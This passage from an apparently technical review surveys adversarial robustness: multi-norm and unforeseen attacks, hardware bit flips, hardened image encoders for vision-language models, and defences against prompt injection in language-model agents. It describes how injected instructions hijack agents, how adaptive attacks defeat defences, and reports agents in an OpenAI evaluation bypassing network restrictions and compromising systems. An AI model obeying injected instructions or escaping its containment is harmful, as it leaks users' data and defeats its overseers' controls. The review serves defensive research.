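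| Looser limit | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| Loosest limit | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |

To match the ordinary model, the constrained model needed four times as much training text and weight matrices that could stretch a vector by a factor of up to 16. These factors multiply across layers to give a Lipschitz bound of 10^264, which is too large for a useful certificate. The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower. In one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the constrained model and 148,480 in the ordinary one, so the constrained model operated far from its worst case. But a certificate needs a proved bound, and Newhouse and colleagues left tighter methods to future work.

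Strict limits worked better on an easier task. A transformer with about 2 million weights and a bound below 2 predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than a standard model's, although the standard model may not have been well tuned. The limits also made training more stable. The large model trained without the normalisation steps that transformers usually need, but the same design failed to train without weight limits.

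In later theoretical work, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that are 1-Lipschitz in each token on a bounded set of inputs. But in October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz limits more useful for stabilising a transformer's training than for certifying its outputs.

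A radius in vector space is also hard to interpret for language, because replacing one word can move its vector a long way. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that instead certifies a number of insertions, deletions or replacements in the text that cannot change a classifier's answer. This suits typing errors and small manipulations, but an attacker who hides an instruction in a document can add whole sentences.

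## Disturbances and tasks the training did not cover

Most of the networks described so far had to withstand a disturbance their designers chose, usually a small change measured in ℓ2 or ℓ∞. In use, a network also faces fog, new cameras, faulty memory chips and attackers who choose other kinds of disturbance. A monitor or a backup may catch some of these even though nobody foresaw them. A robust model can replace the monitor or backup only if its robustness extends to such unforeseen disturbances.

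### Other norms and unforeseen attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against one or two kinds of attack, then let the attacker pick the more damaging kind for each image. The attacks could change an image by at most 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm or about 7.8 in ℓ1 norm. A third attack rotated the image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels.

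| Attacks used in training | Attacks allowed in the test | Empirical robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 71.0% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 16.4% |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 8.7% |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 61.1% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 65.7% |
| ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | A blend of both on one image | 56.0% |

Training against both kinds of attack recovers most of the loss, but each attack added to the training increases the computation, and an attacker who combines the two kinds still gains almost ten points.

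Some of the loss may be unavoidable. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, changing every feature by 0.6 defeats a classifier that averages the 100 weak features, but not one that uses only the strong feature. An attack with an ℓ1 budget of 2 defeats the strong-feature classifier instead, because it can turn that feature from +1 to −1. The same budget lowers the sum of the weak features only from about 30 to 28, so their average is still right 99.7% of the time. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for this problem can have an error rate below 50%, averaged over the two attacks. The theorem explains the trade-off but does not prove that it must occur with photographs, which are much more complicated.

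Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used attacks that differ more from small pixel changes. Three of them add artificial fog, snow or striped noise in an optimised pattern, and the other two warp the image or alter its JPEG compression. They scored networks on 100 ImageNet classes. A score of 100 means a network does as well as the best ones trained against that attack. The last column averages the scores for these five attacks and an ℓ1 attack, none of which was used to train the networks.

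| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Robustness carries over to some extent to disturbances the training did not cover. But a designer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would choose a training budget of 16/255, which does worse than 4/255 against everything else. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 alone and raised the best average score only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training images and uses no attacks, raised the score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy.

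More recent networks have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench in several norms. Their robust accuracy was on average 12.3 points lower than in ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst case. It was usually lowest in ℓ1. If the CIFAR-10 record of 73.71% fell by 23.5 points, the network would make about half as many errors under attack as an ordinary one, instead of about a quarter. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews training on several threats, new losses, larger networks and ensembles, and judges all their gains to be limited.

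Combining a Lipschitz limit with adversarial training helped the LipSSD detector against unfamiliar attacks, although these were still small pixel changes. Added protection can also work against unfamiliar attacks. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), a purifier tuned only for ℓ∞ attacks gave 65.11% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an ℓ1 budget of 12 and 73.57% against an ℓ2 budget of 1.

### Blur, weather and new data sources

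Most changes that a network encounters in deployment are not caused by an attacker. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added blur, noise, simulated fog or an attack. Others used unmodified photographs from a new source, such as ImageNetV2, which other researchers built by repeating the process used to collect ImageNet's test set.

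A network that is more accurate on the old test set is usually more accurate on the new one, whether or not it was trained for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy expected of an ordinary network with the same score on the old set. For example, if ordinary networks that score 76% on ImageNet typically score 64% on the new photographs, a network that scores 76% on ImageNet and 66% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 2 points.

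Synthetic tests barely predicted effective robustness. Among the non-standard models, the correlation between effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and on synthetic corruptions was 0.24, and for attacks it was −0.05. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural changes, and not reliably. In the best case it reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another network trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

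There were exceptions. Adversarially trained networks were steadier across neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly, as attacked images do from their originals. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still less accurate than ordinary ones on the worst frames, by 8.5 and 0.7 points, because adversarial training had lowered their accuracy so much to begin with. The ordinary network was therefore the better choice for recognising objects in video. On a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network beat its ordinary counterpart by 5.7 points.

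*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) suggests a reason for the poor transfer. Blur or a different scanner doesn't necessarily erase the patterns that an attacker can erase with a tiny change. A network that learns to ignore these patterns may therefore lose information that would have survived such disturbances.

The newer evidence is mixed. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review, cites research in which adversarial training made networks less robust on some natural datasets. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that systems that describe pictures resisted common image corruptions better when given adversarially trained image encoders. Those encoders had also trained on web collections with billions of images, which may explain part of the improvement.

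The training method also matters. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) tested its method, SAFT, on 15 kinds of corruption and on re-collected photographs. SAFT lost a smaller share of its clean accuracy than full adversarial training did on three of five benchmarks. This comparison covers only adversarial methods, so it doesn't show that any of them beats ordinary training.

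A designer who knows which change to expect can train for it directly. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* proposes learning a model of natural variation from data and using it, instead of small pixel changes, to produce difficult training images. This could help with snow, for example, if the designer has pictures of snow, but a monitor is most valuable for changes that nobody thought to collect data on.

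### Faults in the hardware

Radiation, heat or low voltage can flip a bit in the memory that holds a network's weights. A Lipschitz limit on the intact network doesn't cover this, because the fault changes the network. But the Lipschitz constants of the intact layers after the fault still limit how much the error can grow.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, worked out this limit. Suppose every layer has N neurons, no weight is larger than w, and the activation function has Lipschitz constant K. If one neuron sends a wrong value of size at most C, and m layers lie between it and the output, then

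output error ≤ C · w · (K · N · w)^m

The wrong value reaches all N neurons of the next layer, which multiply it by at most w and then by K, and each passes on its own error. With C = 1, N = 100, w = 0.05 and K = 0.25, a fault in the last layer changes the output by at most 0.05. Each further layer between the fault and the output multiplies this limit by 1.25, so ten further layers raise it to 0.47. Lowering w to 0.03 reduces the factor to 0.75, and the error then shrinks with each layer.

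The error limits for several faults add up. If the intact network is always within 0.02 of the correct output and the system can tolerate an error of 0.1, it can tolerate any set of faults whose limits total less than 0.08. An engineer can calculate these limits from the weights without running the network on any input. Steep activation functions and large weights make the network less tolerant of faults. However, *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (2017), a follow-up with experiments, warns that a network with very gentle activation functions has trouble learning.

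The bound depends on C. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that if neurons can send arbitrarily large values, no network tolerates even one neuron that sends a wrong value. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, and the usual 32-bit floating-point format makes huge values easy to reach. Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit integer, a single flip changes the weight by at most about half the format's range.

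In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) calculated the expected output error when every bit flips independently with the same probability. Low precision, few connections, bounded activations and few layers all reduce this error. Their most resistant networks replace weights with small lookup tables. A table with six yes-or-no inputs has 64 entries, so one flipped bit changes the answer for only one of the 64 input combinations. These networks remained stable at fault rates where floating-point networks failed sharply, but nobody has shown that they can replace large image or language models. Bacellar and colleagues also note that real faults can come in bursts, whose effect their formulas may underestimate.

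*Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) flipped that same exponent bit in networks with different activation functions. The mean error rate was 35.45% with ReLU, 17.85% with the sigmoid, whose output stays between 0 and 1, and 15.02% with a simplified sigmoid. Much of the remaining damage probably came from weights between 1 and 2 in size, which the flip turns into infinity or an invalid number.

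Bounding the activations thus cut errors by a factor of at most 2.4. By the rule for replacing a protection, it could replace only one that misses at least 42% of the harmful faults. Triple redundancy, which keeps three copies of a weight and takes a majority vote, does far better. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a flip in one copy survives a bit-by-bit vote only when another copy has the same flip, about once in 5,000 cases. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) saves memory by copying only the weights that matter most to the output.

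Error-correcting codes need less memory than three full copies. At the same fault rate, a code that repairs one flipped bit per 32-bit weight would fail on about 5 weights in a million, but it would fail on 4% of weights if 1% of bits flipped. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) found that a modified code kept a network much more accurate than standard error correction did at the 1% rate.

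According to *SANAI* (2026), conventional error correction is reliable but uses a lot of memory and energy. Clipping activations or retraining with simulated faults avoids this, but both methods need training data and cannot restore the original weights. SANAI instead stores the check bits inside existing weights that tolerate small changes. It also cites attacks in which a few deliberately chosen bit flips ruin a network, so good average results under random flips are little evidence that a network would withstand an attacker with access to the memory.

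### Swapping a robust encoder into a larger system

Many vision-language systems turn pictures into numbers with the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) replaced this encoder with a hardened version and changed nothing else, which is close to the first of the two tests proposed at the start.

The language model has learned to read CLIP's particular numbers, so the new encoder φ must reproduce them. The training method, FARE, therefore minimises

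maximum over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_CLIP(x)‖²

where x is the original picture and z the attacked one. The hardened encoder learns to give the attacked picture the numbers that CLIP gives the original. This needs no labels and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The table shows results for LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Each score is an average over two image-captioning tests and two tests of answering questions about images. In the targeted attacks, the attacker tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, and the success rate is the share of the 150 attempts that succeeded.

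| Encoder | Clean score | Score under attack, 2/255 | Score under attack, 4/255 | Targeted attack success rate, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 100% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 2% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 0% |

The robust component therefore made the whole system more robust, but it also lowered the clean score, by 15% with the stronger version of FARE. The score fell most on questions that require reading text in the picture, from 37.1 to 27.6. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object was present, and its score on a test of such hallucinations fell from 84.5 to 76.3. A system that checks LLaVA's answers for ordinary mistakes would have more mistakes to catch after the swap.

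One of the six target texts was a command to send an email, and another was a link to a website. With the original encoder, attackers could make the model output either one every time. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that targeted attacks on LLaVA with the robust encoder FARE largely succeeded again at 8/255, so a robust encoder does not remove the need for a permission limit on email.

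The researchers also tried encoders adversarially trained on web-scale collections of images and texts. These encoders don't reproduce CLIP's outputs, so the researchers trained the rest of LLaVA to work with them. The scores below are for a strong untargeted attack at 8/255.

| Version of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
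| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Web-scale robust encoder | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| The same, with adversarial training of the other parts | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Most of the loss in clean performance was therefore avoidable, but avoiding it took a much larger training effort. The robust encoder was essential. When Malik and colleagues kept the original CLIP encoder in a LLaVA and applied adversarial training to the other parts, the model's clean caption score fell to 54.8 and its score under attack fell to zero.

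The same experiments also tested a defence outside the model, which added random noise to each picture before the ordinary encoder processed it. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on clean pictures. It worked even when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies. In the earlier notation, F(ordinary, on) was close to F(robust, off). Adding noise to the robust model improved it only a little, so a designer facing this attacker could reasonably choose one defence or the other. But Malik and colleagues found that the noise did not hold up against an attacker with full knowledge who adapts to the defence.

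Replacing the encoder also affects whether a backup model fails on the same inputs as the main one. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA images built to fool OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the original encoder and 108.8 with FARE. Different systems can therefore fail together because they share an encoder, although hardened encoders can also share failures with each other.

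The encoder gives much less protection against harmful requests. Schlarmann and colleagues paired 40 of them with pictures designed to make LLaVA comply. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, LLaVA answered 24 with the original encoder and 15 with FARE. With unaltered pictures, it answered 12 and 13. FARE thus removed most of the attack's effect, but it did not reduce the number of harmful requests LLaVA answered without an attack.

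### Which protections this could relieve

A network trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks had an error rate of 38.9% in a test where an ordinary network failed every time. This training could therefore replace only a filter that misses at least 38.9% of the attacks.

| Trained or built-in property | What it could relieve | What remains necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to several attack types | Weak filters for those types | Monitors for other attacks and for blends |
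| Robustness to small pixel changes, when weather or the data source changes | Little, apart from some smoothing between video frames | Anomaly detectors, fallback modes, and new tests after a change of camera or site |
| Bounded activations and low precision | Error correction for the least important weights | Error correction or voting for critical weights, and protection against deliberate bit flips |
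| Robust image encoder | Added noise or purifiers against nearly invisible changes | Filters for harmful requests, checks for ordinary mistakes, and permission limits on actions such as sending email |

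## Language models: training and architecture against injected instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may follow an instruction hidden in the material as if the user had given it. The risk is greatest for agents, which are language models with access to tools such as email, files or a browser. A model that only summarises web pages might produce a false summary, but an agent that can also send email might leak private documents.

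Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) assume in *Meta-SecAlign* that the attacker can insert or change any text in the untrusted material, but cannot alter the user's messages or the labels that mark which text is which. The attack succeeds if the model's answer or action achieves the attacker's aim, even if the model also completes the user's task. The user is assumed to be honest, so jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, are a separate problem.

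The text a model is given to work on should influence the content of its answer without changing which task it performs. A general limit on sensitivity would be the wrong requirement, because a correct summary of an invoice has to change when one digit does, but even a long added paragraph shouldn't make the agent transfer money. A perturbation budget doesn't describe the threat either, because the attacks don't all lie within a small distance of the original text. The attacker may add one sentence or ten pages and can word the same instruction in countless ways.

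### Training a model to prefer the user's task

Meta-SecAlign is a method for training a model to ignore instructions in untrusted text. It relies on the surrounding software to identify this text correctly and put it in a separate type of message.

The training examples come from an ordinary collection of tasks, each with an instruction and some data. In one, the user asks for a recipe and the data is the word "omelette". The training program adds an instruction from another example, such as a question about the origins of yoga, to the data. The original model then writes two answers, one to the recipe request without the added question and one to the yoga question alone. Training on the mixed input x makes the first answer, y⁺, more likely relative to the second, y⁻. It minimises

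loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here π is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to the original. At the start, the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, if y⁺ becomes ten times as likely and y⁻ becomes one-thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.335.

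An earlier method, SecAlign, trained models on data with the injected instruction always at the end, and they learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the developer's instructions come first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignored the request and returned an empty answer. Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data. This raised the share of tasks completed in AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, from 15.5% to 84.5%.

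The source of the training answers mattered just as much. The score was again 15.5% when an older model wrote them, as in SecAlign, and 57.7% when the much stronger GPT-5 did. A model that trains on its own answers doesn't also have to learn another model's style.

The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Attack success rates are shares of test cases.

| Test | Original model | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
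|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing), tasks completed | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| WASP, attack success rate | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent (tool use), attack success rate | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, adaptive attack success rate | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

The large gain in completed AgentDojo tasks is specific to this model, whose original version often failed to issue a usable command or kept repeating itself. The training lowered three other models' scores by 1.0 to 2.1 points. The trained 70B model did better on a test of handling text that contains instructions, rephrasing commands without carrying them out 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original.

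How much protection such training could replace depends on whether the attacker adapts to the model. In InjecAgent, where the attacks are fixed in advance, training cut the attack success rate by a factor of 108, so it could replace a filter that misses about 1% of the attacks that fool the original model. Against an attacker who adapts, training cut the rate by a factor of 2.1, so it could replace only a filter that misses at least 48% of such attacks. Adaptive testing has also defeated many other published defences, and Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection remains unsolved.

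### Rotating the embeddings of data

In an ordinary language model, a token's initial vector, called its embedding, is the same whether the token comes from the user or from a web page. The model has to work out from context whether "delete" is an order or part of a quoted email. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give data tokens different embeddings. Their method splits each data token's vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by 90 degrees:

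(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). Their dot product is −3 + 3 = 0, so a token's data vector is always perpendicular to its instruction vector. The rotation adds no weights. It preserves vector lengths and the distances between data tokens, so the model can reuse most of what it has learned about words. The software decides which tokens to rotate, so an attacker cannot undo the rotation by writing something in the data.

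The model still needs some training to adapt to the rotated vectors. Zverev and colleagues trained it on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, with no attacks. For comparison, they gave a standard model the same training, with markers around the data and a prompt that explained them. Using the same training isolates the effect of the architecture, but because that training included no attacks, the results are not comparable with those of Meta-SecAlign, which was trained on injected instructions.

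They first measured how well models separate instructions from data by placing an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores highly if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised the score by 12.3 to 44.1 points across six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, mostly without making them less useful. It also lowered attack success rates, averaged here over the six models.

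| Benchmark | Standard embeddings | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, tasks similar to the training data | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, other tasks | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. In the first StruQ test, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest that the rotation helps the model track which text is data. With ASIDE, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer onwards, while in the standard model it could do so reliably only after several layers. An internal signal associated with instructions was active on 39% of injected tokens in the standard model and 15% with ASIDE. When the researchers gave the injected tokens unrotated embeddings, the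 ASIDE model followed the injected instructions almost twice as often.

These tests cover single exchanges in which the software can identify the role of every token. An agent works through many steps and may have to decide for itself whether an instruction on a web page is legitimate, and ASIDE doesn't address that decision.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't rely on the model to resist injected instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the untrusted material, and writes a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks security policies before each tool call.

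Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of some meeting notes. The program fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result to Julie. An instruction hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but it can't add a step or change the recipient, because the program was complete before the agent opened the notes. A policy can also block the email if the notes contain information that Julie isn't allowed to see.

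Peters-Gill and colleagues tested groups of agents that delegate work to one another. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and in 0.2% when every agent used it. Without CaMeL, the models would have to be about 65 times as robust to these attacks to match that. One agent's output, which may contain untrusted text, can still become another agent's instructions, so a guarantee for each agent doesn't automatically cover the whole system, as in feedback control. A version of CaMeL that passes untrusted values through a separate channel reduced the success rate to 0.0%. Agents also completed fewer tasks with this version, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

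These tests separated planning from data but used no security policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes reruns of CaMeL in which many attacks succeeded with the policy checks off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but the share of completed tasks fell sharply.

A fixed program also fails when the next step depends on what the agent finds. At an online checkout, for example, the agent may learn that it has to log in first. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan, so *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all do. These tasks also include helpful third-party instructions, which a defence that ignores every outside instruction will miss. DRIFT, in the table below, also starts from a plan but can revise it.

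| Model and defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate, share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o with DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B with Meta-SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and an agent that does nothing would also get a perfect security score. Meta-SecAlign kept the agent useful but lowered the attack success rate by only 2.9 points. The original Llama may have resisted some attacks only because it was bad at using tools. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. They also told every agent not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a protection that a real system could keep.

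### Testing both kinds of defence on the same benchmark

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that type commands to do computer work such as fixing bugs or setting up software. The benchmark combines 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios. Across 19 models without defences, a language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs to be compromised.

On 400 combinations of task and attack, Meta-SecAlign lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% for an 8-billion-weight Llama model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the 70-billion-weight version. By the rule for replacing a protection, it could replace a filter that misses at least 45% of successful attacks on the smaller model, or at least 26% on the larger one.

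The researchers also adapted two system-level controls: Progent, which allows only the actions a task needs, and a CaMeL-style control, which checks each command against a policy derived only from the user's request. Each cell shows the attack success rate, then the share of tasks completed, over about 200 attacked runs.

| Model | No control | CaMeL-style | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% / 48.5% | 31.5% / 41.5% | 35.0% / 43.5% |
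| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% / 23.6% | 31.9% / 25.0% | 30.5% / 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% / 54.0% | 43.0% / 31.5% | 43.0% / 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 55.5% / 71.5% | 55.2% / 64.5% | 63.5% / 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% / – | 9.2% / – | 27.1% / – |

Neither control produced a reduction distinguishable from chance, and Progent greatly reduced the number of tasks completed by three of the four models with data. But Nguyen and colleagues limit this conclusion to their own adaptations. They didn't rebuild CaMeL's interpreter or its quarantined model, so the agent still read untrusted text before choosing its next command, without the separation that the original design depends on.

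The measure of success may also have hidden some of the benefit. The judge counts a run as compromised if the model adopts the attacker's aim, even if the attempt fails, so a control that blocks a harmful command may prevent the harm without improving the score. The judge also missed 24 of the 60 compromised runs that people identified in a sample.

Another experiment in the same work suggests that the software around a model greatly affects whether attacks succeed. The researchers repeated successful attacks with the same model and task in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and only 22.4% succeeded again. Some of the drop could be due to chance, because they repeated only attacks that had already succeeded, and some to agents that made little progress on the task.

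### Whether perfect separation is possible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can never guarantee complete protection in a standard language model. They consider the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool. Their requirement is that these decisions depend only on what untrusted text means. If u and u′ are two versions of a text with the same meaning, and s is the trusted instruction, then

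control(s, u) = control(s, u′)

The argument has three steps. First, the model cannot always tell where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal representations, even the best possible test makes errors at a rate of

½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With TV = 0.9, the test is wrong 5% of the time when both sources are equally common. Second, attention mixes untrusted text into the calculations that determine control decisions. Third, a text can have unlimited rewordings but training covers only a finite number, so correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

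The theorem covers models that process both kinds of text together, have no fixed mechanism for separating them and base their control decisions on the shared result. It also assumes that the internal representations of the two kinds overlap. This is true of ordinary embeddings, since the word "write" has the same vector in an instruction and in an email, but it remains an assumption for later layers, which take context into account. Pant and colleagues measured how far the two kinds of text differ inside Llama 3.1 8B, but this doesn't establish that their representations overlap.

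The third step proves less than "impossible" suggests. A model that hasn't been checked on a rewording may still handle it correctly. A guarantee also doesn't have to rest on a finite set of training examples, since a Lipschitz certificate covers infinitely many inputs. Nobody has a comparable certificate for the meaning of text, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

The requirement also differs from resistance to prompt injection, since a model could meet it perfectly by obeying every injected instruction, however worded. The argument therefore doesn't prove that every trained model must be vulnerable, but it is a good reason not to treat training results as a guarantee.

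Pant and colleagues' argument still partly applies to ASIDE, although they say it provides the separation their result requires. ASIDE avoids the problem of identical embeddings, and an attacker can't forge the rotation. But they also require a mark of origin that survives every layer and that attention cannot modify. ASIDE applies its rotation only once, at the input, and later layers can mix instructions and data. The mark stays readable in experiments, but nothing enforces this, and a model that can tell that text is data may still obey it. These gaps are consistent with ASIDE's attack success rates remaining above zero. CaMeL's planning model is a clearer exception to the argument, because the untrusted text never reaches it.

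### The case for treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that designers should treat an agent's model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. A separate component, the reference monitor, checks every action against an explicit policy before it happens. The policy gives the agent only the permissions its task needs, and information-flow control tracks sensitive data so that it can't leave through a permitted action. The paper examines 11 real attacks on agents and finds that all involved information flowing where it shouldn't. These retrospective analyses suggest what might have prevented the attacks but don't measure how well the controls work.

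The paper argues that even sufficiently robust models wouldn't make system-level controls unnecessary, because a model shouldn't be the only thing that decides what is allowed. It accepts that model-level defences can greatly reduce successful attacks and that system-level controls take engineering effort and make agents slower or less useful. But natural language is ambiguous, so a model can misjudge what the user authorised even without an attack. Its behaviour can also vary between runs or change when an attacker alters the input, while a reference monitor applies the same rule every time. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't fully solve this because both models can fail in the same way.

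This reply is strong for actions that a simple rule can cover, such as sending files to unknown addresses, but weaker when the rule depends on context. Someone has to turn a request such as "don't share anything sensitive" into a precise policy, which the paper describes as an open problem. If a language model writes the policy, the system again depends on that model's judgement.

The paper also considers the opposite objection, that capable agents will break out of any containment. In an internal OpenAI evaluation, agents bypassed their network restrictions through a shared software service and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the paper, the containment failed because it didn't cover this indirect route. That explanation is plausible, but it means that containment depends on its designers knowing every route.

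In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) propose combining robust models with system-level controls. They argue that agents must be able to change their plans, because even a missing software package can make a fixed plan fail, and that some security decisions depend too much on context for simple rules. A model can make those decisions, but the system should restrict what it reads and what it can decide. For example, the model might see a proposed change of plan in a fixed format, without the web page that prompted it, and only approve or reject the change. Training a model to be robust on one narrow task like this is more realistic than training it to be robust on any text an attacker might write.

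## Driving and malware detection: tests of whole systems

Much of the research on attacks against self-driving vehicles tests only whether the attack makes the network's output wrong. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues searched for work from 2017 to early 2024 and found 9,748 papers. They filtered these by venue and topic, then kept only the 21 that attacked a deep learning component and reported a failure of the whole vehicle, such as a collision. Because they left out papers without such a failure, the 21 show that attacks can cause crashes but not how often they do. Studies that measured how often a fooled network leads to a failure found that the rate depends heavily on the rest of the system.

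### Stop signs that the detector missed

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* tested stickers that make object detectors miss stop signs. The researchers filmed printed signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often each detector missed them in each of nine distance ranges. They then simulated a car whose detections were dropped at the same rates, using standard software for tracking, planning and control. Five attack-detector pairs hid the sign 5% to 71% of the time, averaged over the distance ranges. But at every speed between 25 and 35 mph where the car stopped reliably without an attack, it also stopped in all ten runs under attack.

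The 71% overstates the stickers' effect. By the same measure, that detector, an old one called YOLO v2, missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time, and it never found an unaltered sign from more than 20 metres away.

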